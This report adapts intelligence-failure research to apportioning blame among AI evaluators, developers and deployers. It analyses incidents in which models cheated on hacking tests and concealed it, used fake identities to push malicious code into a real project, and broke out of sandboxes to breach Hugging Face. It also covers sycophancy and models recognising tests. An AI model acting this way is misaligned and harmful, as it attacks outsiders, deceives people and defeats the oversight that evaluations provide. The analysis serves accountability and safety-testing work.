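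In *The underlying causes of strategic surprise in EU foreign policy*, Ikani and Meyer (2022) investigated why EU leaders did not expect the Arab uprisings of 2010–11 or Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. They interviewed 55 officials and tested five possible causes of surprise. They did not score the six criteria one by one, but their evidence is relevant to most of them.

Three years before the uprisings, the EU's intelligence centre, INTCEN, wrote a remarkably accurate paper on how unrest might spread across the Middle East. But few officials received it, and its title, *Worst case scenarios for the Narrower Middle East*, made the events seem unlikely and the paper unconvincing.

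In late 2010 EU diplomats in Tunis sent increasingly worried messages that the regime would not last. One interviewee called such warnings routine reporting and complained that Brussels was not listening. This suggests that Brussels paid too little attention, but warnings sent as routine reporting are also easy to overlook, so the senders may share the blame.

Some officials said their superiors wanted softer reports. One described strong pressure to change a report that called Tunisia a "time bomb", and ended up placing the bad news between positive messages. During the Ukraine crisis, a superior in Brussels allegedly asked an official to withdraw an outspoken report, so that Brussels could claim never to have received it. The official refused. Ikani and Meyer could not verify these accounts but heard many like them. If they are true, the superiors were not open enough to warnings, which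 reduces the blame on subordinates who wrote vaguely.

In late 2013, INTCEN warned that Ukraine's President Yanukovych might abandon an agreement with the EU and that serious protests would follow. Both happened, but Russia's seizure of Crimea still came as a surprise. Officials had tended to discount warnings about Russia from Poland and Sweden, which they attributed to national prejudice. Although a reader may reject a biased source, these officials used a country's reputation as a reason not to examine its evidence.

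Ikani and Meyer concluded that hierarchical culture and interference by member states played a large role in both surprises. In their view, limits on the EU's ability to collect intelligence played little or no role, since the United States and Britain had far more spies and did no better. A briefing from King's College London gives capacity more weight in the Ukraine case. The weaknesses it lists include a lack of secret intelligence on Russian military plans and too little expertise on Ukraine.

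### Must producers make themselves heard?

Convincingness is the most disputed of the six criteria, because it makes the producers of a warning partly responsible for whether the recipient believes it. Sherman Kent wanted analysts to be independent of policymakers, while his critic Willmoore Kendall wanted them to help leaders influence events. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, moved the agency towards Kendall's view. He complained that analysts knew how every government worked except their own, and he wanted each assessment to explain what it meant for US policy. Davis recounts that analysts who disliked this change resisted it by invoking Kent's name.

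In 1949 Kent wrote that intelligence was useless if leaders ignored it, and he urged analysts to seek guidance from them. But he later feared that analysts who spent time with policymakers would "serve power rather than truth". He thought analysts should try first to know the facts and be believed, because those who sought influence would come to seem like one more lobby.

Pope (2020), a former CIA officer, argues in *Intelligence Lessons From COVID* that intelligence producers should persuade their readers as well as be right, then check whether the readers heard the warning, believed it and acted. He notes that US agencies can point to repeated and clear warnings about a pandemic, yet the country responded badly. A common failure, he writes, is for a leader to find a warning persuasive but ask to hear more later, which wastes the time to act that the warning provided.

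Pope counts the pandemic as a failure of the whole warning system, including policymakers, so he is not blaming only the producers of warnings. Blaming producers whenever a warning fails to persuade would let stubborn readers blame them for the readers' own errors, and would reward exaggeration. A fairer rule is that a producer must get the warning to someone with the power to act, in words that person understands, and answer their questions. After that, responsibility passes to the reader.

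Davis thinks Kent's and Kendall's models are compatible. An analyst could spend a day or a week helping policymakers, as long as nobody presented that work as an intelligence assessment. Similarly, an evaluator could attend a developer's release meeting to explain its results without voting on the release.

### What does a "fair chance" mean?

Even an attentive reader can misunderstand a vaguely worded warning. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a US estimate from March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". The head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds this meant. Kent had about 65% in mind, but the planners had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

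Kent proposed that "almost certain" should mean about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin on either side. Colleagues he nicknamed the "poets" objected that this gave language a false precision. He conceded that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

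Fixed phrases can also be too coarse for deciding whether to block a model. Kent's "almost certainly not" covered probabilities from about 2% to 12%. If a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as a needless block, a developer should block a model once the risk reaches just under 5%. If an evaluator says only that the model is "almost certainly not" dangerous, the developer can't tell whether the risk is above or below that threshold.

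A vague phrase also featured in the planning for the Bay of Pigs invasion. In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, assessed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to Ikani and colleagues, decision-makers took this to mean success was likely, though the odds were only about one in three. The exiles landed in April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

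The Joint Chiefs were much clearer elsewhere in the same assessment. They wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that without either, the Cuban army could eventually overrun the landing area. They called the supply arrangements "marginal at best" and admitted that their view of the exiles' fighting ability came from second- and third-hand reports.

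The producers were therefore wrong to sum up these doubts in a phrase with no number. But anyone who relied on the phrase was also wrong, because the conditions for success were stated just above it. A reader could have asked what odds the Joint Chiefs meant, as the State Department planner had asked Kent ten years earlier. After the assessment, the government also moved the landing from the town of Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs, so the assessment no longer described the plan that went ahead.

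### When the work answered the wrong question

The six criteria can miss a mistake made before the producers began work. Abdalla and Davies (2021), in *Intelligence, Policy, and the Mandate*, call this a mandate failure and treat it as a third kind, alongside intelligence failure and policy failure. A mandate consists of a ranked list of questions, the money and staff to answer them, arrangements for agencies to cooperate, and permission for risky operations. Leaders and agencies have to set it together, so Abdalla and Davies hold both responsible when it goes wrong.

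In the 1990s the Clinton administration sorted intelligence targets into tiers, with the most urgent in Tier 0, but stopped reviewing them regularly. On 10 September 2001 Afghanistan was in Tier 3, and the US military had not ordered a new map of it for four years. Three presidents kept Iran's internal politics a low priority because they wanted the Shah's help against the Soviet Union. US agencies pushed for years to raise the priority, but received the authority they needed only two months before the Shah left.

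Investigators can easily mistake mandate failures for producer errors, because all they see is a thin report or no report. Policymakers also conduct many inquiries, and they would share the blame for a bad mandate.

Abdalla and Davies go too far when they suggest that agencies consistently produce accurate intelligence once someone directs them to a subject. US leaders asked about Iraq's weapons in 2002 and got the wrong answer. Abdalla and Davies's Afghan example is also weaker than it looks, since the CIA gave Bush dozens of articles related to Bin Laden despite Afghanistan's low ranking. Iran is a better example because presidents knowingly withheld permission, although Jervis found serious mistakes by the analysts there too.

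A developer can cause a mandate failure by asking an evaluator to test a chatbot's advice on adult doses and then selling the chatbot to children's hospitals. An evaluator that tests adult doses properly and says it tested only those has done what it was asked. But if it knew the chatbot would be sold to children's hospitals, it should have objected.

### Questions for evaluators, developers and deployers

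Ikani and colleagues wrote about governments, so their criteria need some adapting. The table below is this report's own synthesis. Each organisation is held to all six criteria because each one both gives and receives information. A hospital, for example, reads the developer's instructions and reports faults back.

| Criterion | Evaluator | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Did its evidence support its findings? | Did its system card and instructions match what it knew? | Did it describe its planned use correctly? |
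| Timeliness | Did it report while the developer could still change the release? | Did it warn deployers before they started using the system? | Did it report early problems quickly? |
| Convincingness | Did it state the main danger prominently, with a number? | Could the deployer's staff understand its warning and act on it? | Did it describe problems clearly enough for the developer to investigate? |
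| Due attention | Did it follow up dangers that others had already reported? | Did someone with power over the release read the findings? | Did someone in charge read the instructions? |
| Openness to unwelcome claims | Did it look for evidence against the result it expected? | Could staff report bad results without harming their careers? | Could staff object to how it used the system? |
| Acceptance of sound analysis | Did it correct its report when others found errors? | If it rejected a finding, did it have evidence? | If it ignored a limit, did it have evidence that the limit did not apply? |

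The three mitigating factors apply to each answer. An evaluator can test a chatbot's advice on children's medicine doses by asking it questions, so missing a common error is hard to excuse. An evaluator has a better excuse for missing a danger in a model that behaves differently during tests.

### A four-step procedure

An investigator using the table may find many shortcomings, most of which did not contribute to the harm. The procedure below, which is also this reference's own synthesis, identifies the ones that did.

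1. **Did the evidence support the assessment?** The evidence includes what the producer had and what competent work within its mandate would have found. If the answer is no, the producer erred.
2. **Did the report convey the assessment in time?** A finding that the reader could not understand, or received too late, is also a producer error.
3. **Would a competent recipient have acted differently on that report?** The investigator imagines a competent reader who has the same report and does not know the outcome. If that reader would have acted differently, the actual recipient made a consumer error.
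4. **Would this recipient have acted on a correct report?** This matters only if the producer erred. If the recipient would have carried on regardless, correcting the producer's error alone would not have prevented the harm.

The first three questions concern fault and the fourth concerns cause. The answers don't determine legal liability. An investigator should ask all four about the evaluator's report to the developer, and then about the developer's instructions to the deployer.

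In one version of the case where the hospital chatbot gave a nurse a dangerous dose for a child, the evaluator had called the chatbot's advice reliable without testing children's doses. Only the evaluator falls short in this version, at the first step. If the developer had delayed earlier products over similar findings, a correct report would probably have prevented the injury.

In the version where a clear finding was hidden, the developer fails the third step as the reader of the evaluator's report and the first step as the author of the hospital's instructions. If the hospital's records showed that it routinely ignored such warnings, an honest warning might not have protected the child, but the developer would still be at fault for hiding the danger.

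Where the hospital dropped its pharmacist's check despite a clear warning, only the hospital falls short, at the third step.

Suppose both the evaluator and the developer erred. The evaluator found that a chatbot gave dangerous answers to 6 in 100 questions about children's doses, but mentioned only "some possibility" of error in an appendix. The developer's managers saw the phrase, did not ask what it meant, and launched the chatbot without a warning. The evaluator had the right evidence but failed to convey it. A competent developer would have asked what the phrase meant, because a wrong dose can kill a child.

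The evaluator's vague report is equally poor however the managers would have responded to a clear one, but how much the vagueness mattered depends on that response. If the managers had acted on clear warnings in the past, a clear report would probably have prevented the injury, and so would a simple question from them to the evaluator. If their emails show that they had decided to launch whatever the tests found, a clearer report would have changed nothing.

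The procedure needs an extra check when either error alone would have been enough to let the harm happen. Suppose the evaluator skipped testing children's doses and called the advice reliable, while the managers had already decided to ignore the results. A correct report would not have stopped these managers, and careful managers would have believed a false one. If the investigator imagines correcting only one party's conduct at a time, neither error seems to have made a difference. But the child would probably have been safe if both had done their jobs, so the investigator should also ask what would have happened with both errors corrected.

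The managers would also escape blame if the investigator asked only whether a competent reader would have acted differently on that report. But they failed to give the test due attention, because they had decided to disregard it before seeing the results.

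## When is an AI evaluation itself at fault?

An investigator has to examine how a test worked to judge whether the evaluator's evidence supported its report. A test can produce misleading results about a model even when the evaluator runs it exactly as planned, and it can also endanger people while it is running. In July 2026, a model that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing tried to attack people who were not involved in the test.

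### How tests mislead

Some tests measure the wrong thing because a model can earn a high score by cheating, without the skill the task was meant to measure. UK AISI tested whether five leading models would cheat on hacking tasks, and all five did, as Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Most would not admit it when asked. Evaluators therefore need to read how a model reached its answers, and they have little excuse if they still report only the scores.

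A test can also leave out a risk. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems during hacking tests. The company admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of misconduct this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being real with signs of being simulated. That omission is fairly easy to excuse, because few people would think of such a combination before it arose by accident. An evaluator that never drew up a list of risks would have less excuse. Yet *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

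Tests often fail to show everything a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, exploited only 5% of instances of a common software flaw. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A milder version of this problem appeared in 2026, when UK AISI ran Claude Opus 4.8 through long hacking exercises. In 153 of 200 runs, the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle, so its rate of misconduct might have been higher if the runs had continued.

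An evaluation may also test a different version or setting from the one people use. UK AISI switches off developers' filters against hacking to measure the most a model can do. The result may accurately measure ability but be a poor guide to the risk from the public product. Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

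Such a mismatch can also lead to a dispute about the result. In a hypothetical case, a nonprofit asks a company's chatbot practical questions about voting and gets many wrong answers. The company objects that the nonprofit used the developer interface, which other companies use to build the chatbot into their products, and that some safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replies that it got similar results on the public website.

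If the nonprofit is right, the mismatch was a flaw in the test that made little difference to the result. But results described as "comparable" could still differ considerably. Asking both interfaces the same questions on the same days and publishing both error rates would settle the matter. Even if the website did much better, the developer interface would still be a real product, and a voter might well use a chatbot that another company had built on it. The nonprofit's mistake would then be presenting one product's results as the other's.

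Models can also recognise that they are in a test, which can distort the result in either direction. After the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AISI study (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. It counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, which was beyond the scope of the exercise, and searched the models' written reasoning for suspicions about the test.

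| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Rarely raised the possibility of a test of its conduct (2% of runs), but often identified one when asked (45%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Ran out of room in most runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Stated in 24% of runs that the responses were fabricated |
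| Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | 1%, 0.3% and 0% | Suspected a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Held back mainly because of practical obstacles |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra may be too high, because a model that treats its surroundings as fake may do things it would not do for real. A model may also behave better than usual if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, so the figures for the newer Claude models may be too low. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether Anthropic had made its newer models safer or the models had become better at spotting tests.

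### Why a test cannot prove an ability absent

A model that succeeds at a task even once has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because better tools, more attempts or further training might have produced a success. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one. They know of no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out all of a model's abilities.

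A clean result is evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how likely the test was to find the danger. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability and that a test never raises a false alarm. If the test detects 80 of the dangerous models, 920 models pass, and 20 of those (2.2%) are dangerous. If it detects only 20, 980 pass, and 80 of those (8.2%) are dangerous. An evaluator could report "no danger found" for a passing model in either case, but a developer that counts a missed danger as 20 times worse than a needless block should release the model at a risk of 2.2% and block it at 8.2%.

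Claude Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate of attempts in exercises of this kind could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. The uncertainty is greater than that because the researchers ran each of 100 exercises three times. More exercises would reduce the uncertainty, but they would not show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

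Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is easier to manage when the danger is people misusing a model. Evaluators then only have to draw out the model's abilities better than likely attackers would, and access to a version without safety training could give evaluators an advantage. When the danger is a model acting on its own, it might use abilities that the testers missed, or deliberately do badly on the test.

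An evaluator can therefore fairly report that it found no danger if it did competent work and explained how strong a conclusion the result could support. For example, UK AISI tested whether two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research, and reported that neither spontaneously tried to do so. It added that it had tested a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models had recognised the test and behaved differently as a result.

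The same words are negligent if the evaluator skipped an obvious test that it had the means to run, or knew a reason to distrust the result and did not disclose it. A general disclaimer such as "Testing cannot cover every risk" does not help much, because it is true of every model and a developer learns nothing about this one from it. A developer would learn far more from a disclosure that the model ran out of room in three-quarters of the runs and that the reported rate is probably too low.

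### Who set the limits?

A developer that limits an evaluator's time, access or scope shares responsibility for what the evaluator then misses, as with any failure of mandate.

The independent evaluator METR disclosed such limits when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they relied solely on Anthropic's report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

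If a danger was visible only in Anthropic's raw test records, METR's reviewers could not have found it, because they did not have those records, and they told their readers so. Most of the responsibility would lie with Anthropic, which controlled the records. METR would still have to justify agreeing to review the report without them, because some readers will notice only that an outside body had checked it.

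METR has much better terms for its investigation of Anthropic's four hacking incidents. Its agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers a wide range of transcripts, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. If METR misses something in those transcripts, the mistake will be harder to excuse.

Limited access can also prevent an evaluator from explaining what it found. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they lacked the training information needed to check this. Anthropic had that information and still could not identify a single root cause. An investigator should therefore not assume that a developer is hiding the cause when an outside evaluator cannot find it.

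### A test that put outsiders at risk

UK AISI itself chose the conditions of its July 2026 test. Its *Incident Report* says the test compared two simulated computer networks for measuring hacking ability. Seven models made 122 attempts to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. In ten of those attempts, models acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

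In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that several cases had come close to succeeding.

UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, so Mythos 5 did not have to break out of the test environment. UK AISI had also switched off the developers' hacking filters and had not told the models to avoid deceiving people. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that some of the task instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. This made the task harder, but models also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

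UK AISI acted as a deployer as well as an evaluator when it connected a model to the internet under its own authority. Besides owing its readers an accurate report, it therefore owed outsiders the same care that any deployer would.

The institute has some defence. It described its configuration as common practice and thought the risk had been acceptable with earlier models. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, two days after UK AISI discovered its own, so the institute could not have learned from them in time. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the models' attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. But he wrote that after the attacks, and hindsight bias makes such judgements easier.

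The case against UK AISI rests on what it could have known and done before the misconduct. It said in August that it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew of a practical precaution. Three days before the misconduct began, news appeared that its own tests had caught five models cheating on hacking tasks. Cheating is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but it was a warning that models might not stay within the rules. UK AISI also had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the misconduct started. Staff then stopped the runs within about an hour.

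UK AISI conceded that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It has since accepted a stricter standard. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". The July test fell short of that standard and, on the evidence above, of what was reasonable at the time.

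### Separating causes by replay

The institute's set-up does not explain why Mythos 5 misbehaved so much more than the other models. During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it was merely confused, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the worst run with some of the information changed.

In long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers made such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They prepared versions with up to 16 added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Each model continued from each version 25 times. Another AI model simulated the internet's responses, so nothing reached the outside world.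 In separate runs, the researchers asked the models directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

With about four corrective statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it carried on in every run, so confusion about the target cannot be the whole explanation.

The researchers then kept the 16 statements and added a section that told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 carried on in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues are concerned that it disregarded the instruction at all, but the other 22 runs matter just as much for assigning blame, because they are evidence that a clear prohibition, which UK AISI had not given, might well have prevented the attack. Such a prohibition might not have worked reliably, though. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 received the faulty instructions in ten of the original runs,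 and in seven of those it tried to attack the route that the instructions ruled out.

Replaying the same situation with a different model tests the other possible cause. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in these replays, so the situation alone does not make every model attack. Opus 5.5 may have behaved differently partly because it recognised the test.

Anthropic applied the same method, which it calls resampling, to its own incidents and found that the causes varied. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so missing information was an important cause. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

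Replay can also show that a model is less safe than its original run suggested. A third Anthropic model had stopped its attack once it realised that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it kept attacking in most runs, so the original outcome may have been luck.

The method has several weaknesses:

- **The replays are simulations.** A model that treats its surroundings as fake during a replay is correct, and may behave differently when they are real. UK AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main comparison for this reason.
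- **The copy was not exact.** The original summary contained misleading words such as "persona" for real people. The researchers replaced these with neutral wording in every version, so they did not measure how much the original wording had contributed.
- **The question matters.** When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.
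- **Replay does not reveal motives.** Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and those reasons always favoured continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but they infer it largely from what the model wrote, which may not reflect everything that shaped its behaviour.

Replay also cannot establish fault. It can show that a prohibition would probably have stopped the model, but not whether a careful evaluator would have thought to include one, which depends on what evaluators knew in July 2026.

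### How the two accounts differ

In its first response, Anthropic said that the incident showed the need for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasted the accidental internet access in its own incidents with the deliberate access in UK AISI's.

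By October Anthropic was more critical of its model. Its assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), again mentions the internet access and missing safeguards, but also reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the test's scope in 9 of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

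Anthropic had already changed its view of its own incidents in the same direction. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Both changes went against the company's interest, which makes them more credible.

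UK AISI admitted its own mistakes in August, then focused on the model in its October study. The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 behaved worse than the other models they tested. They shared and discussed their findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. UK AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

Anthropic and UK AISI still disagree about why newer Claude models behave better. Anthropic suggests that improved training has helped, and it found in experiments that more of this training reduced biased reasoning. UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models simply recognise the tests. Anthropic's experiments provide useful evidence, which UK AISI could not have produced, but they do not rule out that explanation, because a model might also recognise a test for biased reasoning.

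The counterfactual test points to both UK AISI and Anthropic. Effective network controls would have kept the attack from reaching outsiders, whichever model UK AISI was testing. A model that stayed within the limits of its task would not have attacked them, even with open internet access. UK AISI is at fault for the set-up, largely by its own account. Whether Anthropic also fell short depends on what its earlier tests had revealed about Mythos 5 and what it did with the results. Legal liability is a separate matter, and a negligence claim would be difficult because UK AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

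## When has a developer misread or overridden warnings about its own model?

A developer usually has more evidence about its model than outsiders do. This evidence includes test scores, testers' impressions and alerts from monitoring software. If the model later causes harm, an investigator has to establish whether the evidence contained a usable warning and who decided not to act on it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published accounts of two such cases, one involving a chatbot that flattered its users and the other involving AI agents that broke into another company's systems.

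### The chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, pleasing users even when that was bad for them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

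OpenAI explains its decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its automated tests, which covered personality as well as skills such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch had said that this one "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' positive reactions.

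None of the checks before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work wasn't part of its release process. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The A/B test then measured success partly by the same ratings. People often like being flattered, so a good result was hardly any evidence that the model did not flatter them.

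OpenAI chose to launch despite its testers' unease. Willison (2025) thought its biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its testers, and OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". That admission is credible because it went against the company's interest, but OpenAI made it after seeing the outcome. The warning was weak at the time. "Slightly off" is as vague as the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance", and nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for flattery. Some of them were more concerned about tone and style.

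Even so, a competent manager would have asked the testers what felt off. OpenAI describes its choice as between launching the update and withholding it, but it could also have spent a few days investigating the testers' impressions. It mentions no deadline that would have prevented this. It also does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If they had complained about most of the five major updates since May 2024, managers had some reason to discount this complaint.

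Even a clearer warning might not have stopped the launch. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but mostly to track progress, and it might have treated a bad score for sycophancy the same way. Much of the fault therefore lies with whoever decided which results could stop a launch. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.

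### Comparing system cards with test results

An investigator can check a system card's safety claims against the test results, as the Senate committee checked officials' statements against the intelligence. Suppose OpenAI had written that users liked the GPT-4o update and that its behaviour tests had found no serious problem. Both statements would have matched the results, but the overall impression that the model was well behaved would have had little support, because no test covered sycophancy.

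A dispute over another OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, shows how hard the comparison can be when the developer also writes the rules. OpenAI's safety plan required extra safeguards for models with a certain degree of autonomy, and the company maintained that this model was not autonomous enough to need them. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove its claim, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in tests of how well models complete tasks on their own.

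The Midas Project's evidence makes it harder to justify a flat denial that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough to need the safeguards, but it does not show that the model was. The model did better than its rivals, but all of them might still fall below the level that OpenAI had in mind. If OpenAI's tests merely failed to find the required autonomy, OpenAI could say so, but that is a weaker claim than saying the model lacked it. US analysts made a similar mistake in 2002 when they turned a reasonable suspicion about Iraq into a statement that it "has" chemical weapons.

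One defence of OpenAI was that its criteria were ambiguous. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) had read the relevant documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing the model. This is a strong reply, because OpenAI wrote the rules and could have changed them. If a company resolves an ambiguity only once it has a model to release, it can choose the interpretation that allows the release.

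The Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, a California law that requires developers to publish a safety plan and keep to it. That allegation is separate from the question of whether the test results supported OpenAI's claim, because a court might accept OpenAI's reading of its plan as reasonable and still find the evidence for the claim weak.

Some models also have no system card. OpenAI publishes system cards for major launches, but the model that caused most of the damage in its worst known incident was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

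### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's tests of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI was the developer, evaluator and deployer, so the warnings passed between its own staff.

Many of those warnings concerned an internal server that supplied the agents with software. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving messages for one another on it since May, and some had used it to reach the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

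| Date | Warning | Who received it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team that OpenAI does not name | No decision on record |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network, which staff traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call response staff | Advised that there was no need to stop the test |
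| 5–7 July | After the server failed late on 4 July, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it | Incident responders | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and closed the known holes by 6 July; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | No alert on record, although agents found Hugging Face users' login details on 10 July and broke in from 11 July | Nobody | Nothing |
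| 19–29 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity on 19 July, and the next day staff found evidence linking it to Hugging Face | Incident responders, then executives | Began stopping the tests on 19 July; told Hugging Face on 20 July; reported the research models shut down by 23 July; stopped training on 25 July; found and shut down one more version on 29 July |

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, give a similar timeline and describe it as a 64-day sequence of failures, from 26 May to 29 July. Their dates match OpenAI's, but they leave out that OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July, 54 days after the first warning. The last ten days are relevant to how well OpenAI contained its models, but the break-in at Hugging Face was already over.

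Their entry for 27 June also mentions roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Those totals come from a later outside investigation that focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, so they don't show how much activity the on-call staff could see in June.

The Next Web's headline *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* overstates what OpenAI admitted. The company said only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Whether that would have prevented the breach depends on what the response would have been.

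### Who failed to act on the warnings?

OpenAI does not say whom the team told about its observation, so it is unclear who was at fault on 26 May. If the team did not report the observation, it made a producer error. If it told managers who then did nothing, the managers made a consumer error. The team's messages from that week would probably show which happened.

The on-call staff did better at first on 27 June, when they worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But they then advised that the test could continue. OpenAI doesn't say why, but the staff may have thought that an agent scanning a network during a hacking test was just doing its task. Israel's analysts made a similar mistake in 1973, when they saw Egypt's army massing and decided that it was holding an exercise.

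Their investigation may also have been too shallow. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the evening before the alert, and had created two administrator accounts of their own. Responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, after the server had failed. A closer look in June might have made it obvious that the puzzling alert was an emergency.

Stopping the test would also have done little harm, because no customers depended on it and OpenAI could have run it again later. Even if a break-in at another company were only 20 times as harmful as a needless pause, OpenAI should have paused the test if the chance of a break-in was above about 5%. It is hard to see how staff could have been confident the risk was lower once they knew agents were using the server in ways nobody had intended.

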